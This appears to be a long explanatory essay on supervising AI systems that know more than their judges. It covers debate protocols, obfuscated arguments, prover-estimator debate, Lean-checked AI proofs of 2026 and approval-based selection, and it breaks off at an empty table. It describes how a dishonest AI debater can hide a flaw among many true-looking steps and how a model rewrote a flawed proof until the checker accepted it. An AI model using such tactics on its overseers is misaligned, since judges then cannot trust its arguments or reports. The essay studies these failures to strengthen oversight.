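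Debating in rounds let a dishonest debater make only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, which left the honest debater with no false claim to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) addresses this by adding a question to every round about which answer the round's claims support, so the honest debater can dispute the implication itself. The rules also deduct a small part of the score for choosing what to debate next, to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever.

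Probabilities needed their own rule. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater will win 98 times out of 100. A scoring rule fixes this by penalizing the overconfident debater heavily in the other two cases, so that the honest figure scores better on average.

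### Questioning a copy of the debater

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. A debater can make a claim with two meanings, one that is true and one that supports his answer, and switch between them depending on which one the opponent attacks.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Three primes are no higher than 5, so he needs two more, and he claims that two lie "between 5 and 10". If his opponent disputes that count, he can say he was including 5. If she objects that this counts 5 twice, he can say he meant only the numbers above 5.

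Cross-examination lets her question a copy of her opponent, saved at the moment he made the claim. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its answer to protect the part under attack. She asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, she disputes the claim that there are two such primes, because only 7 qualifies. If it says yes, she accepts the claim and disputes the addition. She can ask about ten fresh copies the same question, and if their answers conflict, she can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the debate, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to present.

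The same trick appeared in a physics debate about an iceberg with trapped air, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not. If it means the ice and the air, part of it has not sunk, because the air has escaped. A copy would have to choose one meaning before knowing what the objection would be.

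Human debaters can't be saved and copied as an AI system can, so they used a substitute that relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the round in which the claim first appeared, agreed on what it meant and replayed the debate from there. The team also suggested having debaters work in pairs, so that a partner who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer in place of a copy.

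Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest debater might still succeed by staying vague, although a claim too vague to question should also be too vague to support an answer. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle problems beyond PSPACE, again if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can find

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is. Elizabeth Barnes could not find it when she argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. That seemed to imply higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer squirt. She was fairly sure this argument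 was wrong but could not say which step failed.

Under the rules, an argument counted as sound if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so the dishonest side would have won. Reversing that rule would not help, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long argument by saying it must be wrong somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano found that a debater could produce such arguments deliberately. To defend an answer, he looks for a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must be strong enough to support his answer if the judge accepts it, and must sound like something an honest debater would say. He then supports the smaller claim in the same way. An engineer defending an unsafe spillway, for example, might say that the rock under the floor is porous enough to carry off most of the water. Nobody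 has drilled into the rock, so neither he nor his rival knows whether this is true. After many such steps, he is either defending something true or relying on so many false claims that the conclusion follows easily.

A version in formal logic shows why nobody can find the mistake. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim, F. He picks any claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of his two claims is false, either "if A, then F" (when A is true) or "A" (when it isn't), and neither debater knows which.

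A debater can split any claim P by picking a claim B that is equally likely to be true or false, then asserting both "if B, then P" and "if the first statement is true, then P". Both statements are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. If he starts with a false claim and splits every claim in each round, after ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

A judge who checks 20 steps at random out of 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of finding a single flaw. If she started out thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, finding no flaw in those 20 steps should raise her confidence in the argument from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. She would need to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. An opponent who knew where the flaw was could point to it, and she would then need to check only that step.

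A judge may also doubt an honest argument if it is long, because she can have a small doubt about each of many steps. Suppose an honest argument has 30 independent steps and the judge trusts each at 98 per cent. Her trust in the whole argument is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. At 99 per cent per step it is 74 per cent, and to trust the whole at 90 per cent she would have to trust each step at more than 99.6 per cent. Her trust in the whole is higher if her doubts overlap, for example because several steps depend on the same measurement. But a dishonest critic who says there is probably a mistake somewhere in the 30 steps will sound reasonable.

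Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could construct a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every claim. The honest arguments they gave for comparison had around 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater on a small final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

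Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. If RSA-2048 has such factors, one of them must be smaller than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of their example, the dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims there is no prime factor up to X, and none between X and the square root.

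One of the two claims is false, but the honest debater does not know which. If she could tell each time the dishonest debater split the range, about a thousand choices would lead her to the factor, and she would have broken a code that people rely on because no one can find such factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that her proof contains a mistake and that he does not know where it is.

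Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws, and they believed many important decisions had no argument of either kind. One response is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps the judge can check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a way to do this for calculations that involve chance. One debater states a probability for each step, the other accepts it or objects, and the judge settles only the disputed probability. This removes the hidden steps, but it works only if debaters can write every step down.

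### The expert's short reason

Experts often reach a conclusion without going through an argument a lay judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write an argument that would give a layperson the same confidence.

Suppose an engineer who has inspected hundreds of dams decides that a dam's drains are half blocked because the trickle from them is too thin and did not pick up after last week's rain. Another dam engineer would accept this reasoning, knowing how such a trickle usually behaves. For the board member, the first engineer would have to explain how rain reaches the drains, how long this takes in that kind of rock, how much water they should carry at the reservoir's present level, and why nothing else would make the flow so thin. He would also have to support each of these points. If the explanation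 took 30 steps and she trusted each at 98 per cent, she would be much less sure of the conclusion than he was, even if he was right.

The expert's short reason depends on domain knowledge, including judgment he acquired from many earlier drains. The long version is a different argument that he had to construct for the judge, and he may not be able to tell whether every step is correct. A rival with a false but plausible account may then do just as well, because the expert can tell from experience that the rival's conclusion is wrong but not which step is wrong. Even if he could reliably find such flaws, he might be unable to convince the judge that they are flaws.

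In the discussion under the *Debate update* post, one reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether her opponent's argument was the kind that hides its flaws. The objection was that her evidence might be a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that this approach gets messy. If she tells the judge so, she is asking the judge to defer to her. Deferring may be sensible if she has a good record, but the judge is then no longer weighing the argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which debate might verify, from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, for which they thought debate was less suitable. AI systems learn a great deal by finding patterns in data.

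### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to find the false claim. Here he only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and the other debater has to show that his figures are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the procedure as follows, with one AI system as the prover and another as the estimator:

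1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states how likely "yes" is to be right. The prover gets a small starting payment, which is larger on average the more the estimator's figure agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator states how likely those claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
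4. These new figures imply a probability for the question that the prover has just split. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover chooses the small claim whose figure seems most wrong, and they repeat the last three steps with that claim.
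6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and that judgment replaces the estimator's new figures in the scoring.

The estimator loses whatever points the prover gains. A dishonest estimator must eventually contradict either itself or the human judge, and the points at stake grow with each round, so an honest prover can recover from early losses.

Suppose the prover supports a false answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator says that the answer is certainly wrong and that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. The prover splits one claim into ten, and the estimator puts each of those at 99 per cent. After another split the figure is 99.9 per cent, and a person judges one of 1,000 possible claims. If the prover has said that 99.9 per cent is too low, it gains 0.001 of the points at stake in the 999 cases where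 the claim is true and loses 0.999 of them in the one case where it is false, so on average it gains nothing. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent guessing at random would have found this flaw once in 1,000 attempts and lost the rest.

### What the proof covers

The proof has two parts. First, an honest prover that can split the question suitably and answer all the smaller questions will earn at least a certain reward, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover that often gives wrong answers, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low and does not need much more computing power than the prover. Together these imply that a prover trained to its best strategy, against an estimator that responds well, will answer all but a small share of questions correctly.

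The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still win with a wrong answer on some of them. It also applies only to the end of training, and the proof doesn't show that training gets there. The proof builds the estimator by a method that needs the true answers, so nobody could use that method in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. Each extra claim in a round multiplies the computing that the proof allows the estimator by at least eight, so each round can have only a few claims.

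The prover also has to split the question in a stable way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that these errors reverse the main answer is at most ρ times ε. A lower ρ means a more stable split.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. The conclusion fails only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If 15 of them, picked at random, are wrong, the conclusion is certain to fail, but each of the 60 has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In an argument of 30 steps that must all be correct, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If that step is picked at random, each step has only a one-in-30 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 30.

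Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a sound 30-step argument by claiming that exactly one step is wrong but that it does not know which. It would give each step about a 97 per cent chance of being correct, and an honest prover could show only that this was about three points too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that true arguments with no stable version will lose this way. They consider this the safe kind of error, since the estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough human judgments.

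The condition is easy to get wrong. The main theorem of the original 2025 version contained an error in how it defined stability, which three researchers who joined as co-authors found and corrected. The corrected version, from July 2026, recommends ways to try the method with language models, such as training the estimator several times for each time the prover is trained, but reports no experiments. Elasky and colleagues mention the protocol as a way to deal with obfuscated arguments, but did not test it in their debates between AI models.

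### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by three of the same researchers with Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler protocol. The first debater again splits a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the split is too fragile. Otherwise the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. The opponent does not need to know or estimate which claims are false.

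If the majority claim is false, at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies must be wrong or fail to support it. One random check therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of finding a bad study. Twenty independent checks would have about a 99.7 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 2 per cent for finding the single flaw among 1,000 steps.

Each study may need several rounds of debate, and the chance of catching a false claim falls with each level. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance. That is a lot of debates for one question, but if each claim had 99 parts, a full check over three levels would involve about 970,000 small claims.

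Li and colleagues prove that this works for each question separately, and that honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other one does. They also prove that no procedure can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments one at a time. The number of small questions people must answer grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. For a three-level argument in which every claim depends on 30 others, that is on the order of 27,000 questions. So arguments in which everything has to be right remain out of reach unless somebody finds another source of information about the steps, such as the machine-checked proofs that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for mathematics.

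Li and colleagues report no trials with people or models. All these proofs assume that the human answers the final small question correctly, so they do not rule out judge hacking at that step. A small question may also need domain knowledge, as the one about the trickle from the drains does.

Claims that something is safe tend to be fragile in the sense that ρ measures. The engineer who calls the spillway unsafe has to establish only one serious defect, but the one who calls it sound needs every slab, joint and drain to be good enough, so his argument may have a ρ in the dozens. He could lower ρ if the design has some slack. If the slabs would stay down with a quarter of the drains blocked, or with several anchors rusted through, a mistake about one drain would no longer overturn his conclusion, and the board could learn something useful from a few random inspections.

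## Using tests that do not require understanding

Every procedure so far has required the judge to settle at least one question about the subject itself. Some claims can be tested without that. If someone says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the board member can multiply the two numbers without knowing how he found them. She still has to know what she asked for. If she wanted the prime factors of 1,001 and he answered 11 and 91, the product would be correct, but the answer would be wrong because 91 is 7 times 13 and therefore not prime.

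### Results anyone can see

A spectator can see who won a game of chess or Go without following either player's plan. She can be less sure who is stronger, because a player who wins 70 per cent of games against a rival will still lose about one best-of-three match in five.

People test computer programs in a similar way, by running them and looking at the output. Suppose the water board buys a program that sorts its inspection records by date, and a clerk checks that the dates come out in order. A program that deletes every record would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The clerk should also have checked that all the records were still there, which he could have done without reading any code if he had thought of it.

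The program may also fail on records that the clerk never tried. If it fails on 1 per cent of inputs, it will pass 100 randomly chosen tests about 37 per cent of the time, and 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time. Passing 300 tests is therefore good evidence that the program fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs like the ones tested. But passing them is almost no evidence against a fault that someone planted to appear only on one particular date.

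The board could also test its engineers by asking them for predictions. Suppose the first engineer thinks the drains are working and gives an 80 per cent chance that the trickle will at least double after the next heavy rain. The second thinks they are half blocked and gives 30 per cent. The board member can measure the trickle with a bucket and a watch, without knowing any hydraulics. If she thought the two accounts equally likely beforehand and the trickle at least doubles, the odds in favour of the first engineer's account become 80 to 30, a probability of about 73 per cent. If it doesn't, they become 20 to 70, or about 22 per cent.

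The test works only because the engineers disagree about the rain. If both had said 80 per cent, the result would not help her choose between them, however accurate they turned out to be. The test also covers only the drains. She has no equally quick way to test whether working drains are enough to hold the floor down in a flood.

### What a proof checker checks

A computer checks every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so obfuscation cannot hide an error. A reader who trusts the checker does not have to follow the proof but still has to know what the theorem says. Lean might one day settle the abc dispute.

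A small error in the statement can turn it into a different theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so stating the theorem for all natural numbers makes it false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could disprove that version in a line or two, and the computer would correctly accept the disproof, which would show nothing about the original theorem.

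The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives guidelines for people who claim to have proved something. The code must form a complete project that compiles without errors, and the file with the main theorem must be among those the computer checks. The proof must also use only Lean's standard axioms, because an extra axiom could assert the result. On the Lean community's chat forum, users discussed claimants who had altered the theorem's statement or assumed axioms of their own. One user suggested a separate file that contains only the statement, so that everyone tries to prove the same thing.

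### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

In 2026 several mathematical claims appeared that nobody could read in a reasonable time, so mathematicians had to rely on such checks. The first concerned the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time, called a blowup. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

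On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof that a blowup can happen and a version in Lean. An internal AI system had produced the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

The exact statement matters here. Clay's official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, gives four ways to win the prize, two by proving that smooth flows last forever and two by proving that they can break down. In the last two, an outside force may push the fluid, much as a spoon stirs coffee. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that OpenAI's construction relied on such a force. It answered the question as Clay posed it, but left open whether a fluid can break down with nothing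 pushing it. A lay reader of the headline would probably not have known there were two questions.

Mathematicians accepted the result before they understood it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. But Javier Gómez-Serrano, who studies such problems at Brown University, told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". On 11 September, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review.

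A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code did not match the written proof. In one place, the written proof bounds the size of a function using four more of its derivatives (rates of change) than the bound covers. The closest Lean theorems need five more, so they prove something weaker. In another place, the Lean code reaches a different inequality by a different method.

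They describe a simpler example of how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

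An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it need not keep the argument it started from, and if that argument is wrong, it has to find another. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

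Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether a forced fluid can blow up can rely on the Lean code and ignore the written proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound has to check it herself, because the code does not contain it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, among the claims. The panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

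Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal version could contain problems.

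Readers had good reason to treat the manuscripts with Lean proofs differently from those without. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems correctly, and that for 2 per cent of the other 3,700 it writes a wrong proof that its developers fail to catch. They would publish 374 results, and 74 of them, about 20 per cent, would be wrong, even though each wrong proof had only a small chance of getting through. A proof checker removes almost all of these errors if people have stated the theorems correctly. Specialists still need to read the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and they read much more slowly than the model writes.

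### Yang-Mills and Riemann

In another case, experts openly certified a proof they had not fully understood. On 26 October OpenAI said a model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, another of Clay's seven. Yang-Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof was meant to show that the theory rests on firm mathematical foundations. It did not address the other part, the "mass gap". OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

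According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists used their expertise to check that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and a computer checked the proof. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

The largest case came ten days later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate.

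Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. A person who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to get through the code. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had checked four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and specialists in number theory and Lean had vetted it.
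- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also checked an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run.

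Someone who knows no number theory can assess much of this. She cannot judge whether the formal statement is right, but she can see that it was in the library before this proof existed, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. She can also ask whether the checkers are independent, as the board member asked of engineers who might have copied each other. Programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a bug that would make them wrongly accept this proof. Outsiders had no comparable tests in the abc dispute.

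The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claimed a more general version. The certificate also supports one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because the Riemann hypothesis implies it. This doesn't show that OpenAI's argument was sound, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

By December, no journal had published a complete human-readable version of the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Clay had not decided whether to award the prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but said no human fully understood it yet. Clay's rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, which a proof checked only by computers may not easily meet.

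On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper that claims a Navier-Stokes blowup without an outside force. Strangers could confirm Alpöge's Riemann result in a day, but they could not yet confirm this one because the team did not release a data file needed to check a key step. Nobody outside the team had verified the claim when Hindustan Times described it in late November.

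### When the answer key is wrong

A lay judge can also test an expert or an AI system on questions whose answers are already known, and count the correct responses. She only has to compare the responses with an answer key, but a specialist had to write that key and may have made mistakes.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems so that a computer could mark the final answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

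*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects, had similar problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, and it is probably a solid. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers later partly confirmed FutureHouse's finding in their own review.

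Errors like these affect strong candidates most. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. An expert who answers every question correctly scores 80. A system that scores 85 must have given at least five wrong answers that match the key, perhaps because it made the same common mistake as the people who wrote the questions. A lay judge who only compared the scores would prefer the system. She would probably never learn that the key was wrong, because the people best able to notice its errors are the ones who lose marks for disagreeing with it.

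### Whether checking is easier than producing

People's ability to supervise AI systems that know more than they do depends partly on whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that checking is generally easier. If people can recognise good work that they could not have done themselves, they can use it and reward AI systems for it in training.

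Leike's first examples came from formal problems in computer science, such as checking proofs, where most researchers believe that solutions are much harder to find than to verify. Leike also gave examples from sport and games, consumer products, employment and academic research. Football fans can tell which team is winning, though few could play. Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build one. Reviewers spend a few hours on a paper that took months to write, and although they often disagree, their verdicts are better than random.

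He also gave nutritional supplements as an exception. Buyers can't tell whether the pills contain what the label claims without laboratory equipment, and the market has many poor products. The phone example partly shares this weakness. A buyer can feel how heavy a phone is and see how long the battery lasts, but she can't tell whether its software leaks her messages.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied the next day with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thought the belief that checking is easier than solving came largely from problems in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Because NP includes only problems that are easy to check, comparing checking with solving on those problems is biased toward finding that checking is easier.

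His counterexample comes from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. For example, a program of a few lines could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. Determining whether that program stops would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

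Wentworth's example refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it applies less to a judge who can choose what she will accept. She could accept only programs whose loops repeat a fixed number of times, and all of these would stop. Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics by requiring the person making a claim to supply a proof in a form that a simple program can verify. This shifts the work to the producer, who usually knows more. But some good answers may have no checkable form, or none that anyone can practically produce, and a judge who insisted on one would have to reject them.

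Bastounis and colleagues' result about translation has a similar limit. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than Turing's problem. That rules out a method that works on every text, but a careful specialist can still compare one written proof with its Lean version, as they did.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked kinds of research by how easily people can check them. The easiest was work that aims to raise a measurable number, such as a model's score on a test. Next came ordinary science, such as physics, biology and computer science, where experiments and established methods let researchers correct one another, though slowly. He thought conceptual research, including philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some alignment research, was the hardest to check because it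 can't rely on experiments or formal proofs. But much alignment research is experimental, and he hoped that people could check AI systems' work on that first and use the results to make progress on the conceptual part.

On this scale, the mathematics of 2026 is close to the best case for Leike. Volunteers took a day to verify a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what the claim meant and what would count as a proof. Engineers have no such agreement about what makes a spillway sound. They could prove in Lean that a slab stays down under a given pressure with a given number of working drains, but the proof would be only as reliable as those two figures, which somebody has to measure at the spillway.

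## How an AI comes to choose actions no human expert can assess

The two engineers agree on which figures would settle their dispute. But in the invented river basin, where an AI system proposes a schedule of water releases for every dam, even specialists working together might not know what to measure. People could end up in that position without anyone intending to build a system they can't supervise, because choosing actions by human approval tends to lead there.

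### An expert with no human equivalent

Even a committee of specialists might misjudge a plan that draws on more fields than one person can learn. Suppose a proposed schedule for several dams releases most of the water at night. A hydrologist finds the flow acceptable for the river banks, an ecologist for the fish, and an engineer for the spillways. The fault might lie in a combination that none of them considered, such as cold water reaching the spawning grounds whenever one dam's gates are shut. Twelve specialists would have 66 pairs of fields and 220 groups of three to check. Together they know enough to find the fault, but they might not find it before the board has to vote.

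A committee doesn't help when an AI system has learned more about one field than any person knows. For example, the system might have learned from the sensor records of thousands of dams that a certain vibration comes before a slab lifts, a pattern no engineer has noticed.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, may need more computation than a person can do. Irving and Askell still think such questions have right answers, and suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, no biases and unlimited time to think. Nobody can run that test, but it defines what it would mean for an action to be bad even though every living expert approves of it.

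### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Professionals would hardly ever have considered AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, and some commentators first took it for a mistake. DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

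The experts could see the whole board and knew all the rules. They lacked only the judgment to see where the move would lead. The game's result gave them some evidence within hours, but not much, since a player can win despite a bad move. Anyone who still doubted the move could have had strong programs play hundreds of games from the same position and counted the wins.

The move's strangeness was no reason to trust it. In the fourth game Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated unlikely, and the program replied with several odd moves that were plain errors and lost the game. A spectator who could not judge the moves would have struggled to tell the good odd move from the bad ones until the games were over. The water board could not replay a river basin hundreds of times to find out whether its odd schedule was good or bad.

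### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a harder case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design of an air conditioner would not understand from it why the air comes out cold.

An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats up and gives off that heat outdoors. It then lets the fluid expand, which makes it very cold, and blows the room's air across the cold pipes. The design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had worked out in the thirteenth century. Even someone who found the exact blueprint by chance would have had no reason to expect it to work. A longer account of the idea, *strong uncontainability*, contrasts the air conditioner with methods that medieval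 people could have judged, such as diverting a stream through the living room.

A person can therefore have the whole plan in front of her and still not foresee what it will do. Nobody has hidden anything from her, so her only obstacle is a lack of knowledge. She also couldn't tell the air conditioner from a similar box that did nothing or one that filled the room with poison.

The example depends on nobody running the machine or explaining it, a condition that Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* states explicitly. If somebody switched it on, people would feel the cold air within minutes. An explanation might also convince them, perhaps with a demonstration that air warms up when squeezed. But running the machine reveals only the effects that people notice. Engineers knew exactly why the air was cold, yet manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants for more than forty years before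 chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

The example also doesn't show how many unknown regularities are left for an AI system to find. *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides. People in earlier centuries could not have foreseen what later generations could do, so it would be surprising if people had already found all the laws that matter. Human psychology looks especially likely to hold surprises. But people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no ordinary reaction will turn lead into gold, and no amount of intelligence will beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. So people might easily check the arithmetic in a plan for the river basin but have no way to check its assumptions about how fish or farmers will respond.

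### Choosing by approval

Neither example explains why a system would pick out the very actions that people misjudge. Suppose the developers of the river-basin system have it generate 1,000 schedules. A panel of engineers scores each one, and the board adopts the schedule with the highest score. The process resembles an advocate's search for an argument that works on the judge, except that here it selects the action itself. Each score has two parts:

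score = true value + rater's error

Assume that the average schedule is worth 0, that the true value and the error both follow bell curves, and that the error is independent of the value. The unit is the standard deviation of the true values, so about two-thirds of the schedules are worth between −1 and 1. A panel that could identify the best of 1,000 schedules would get one worth about 3.2 on average.

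If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. True value accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the chosen schedule's true value is on average half its score, or about 2.3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the scores have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16, and the highest score is about 10.2. True value then accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the chosen schedule's true value averages about 1.0.

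| Spread of the rater's error | Best of 1,000: score | Best of 1,000: true value | Best of 1,000,000: score | Best of 1,000,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
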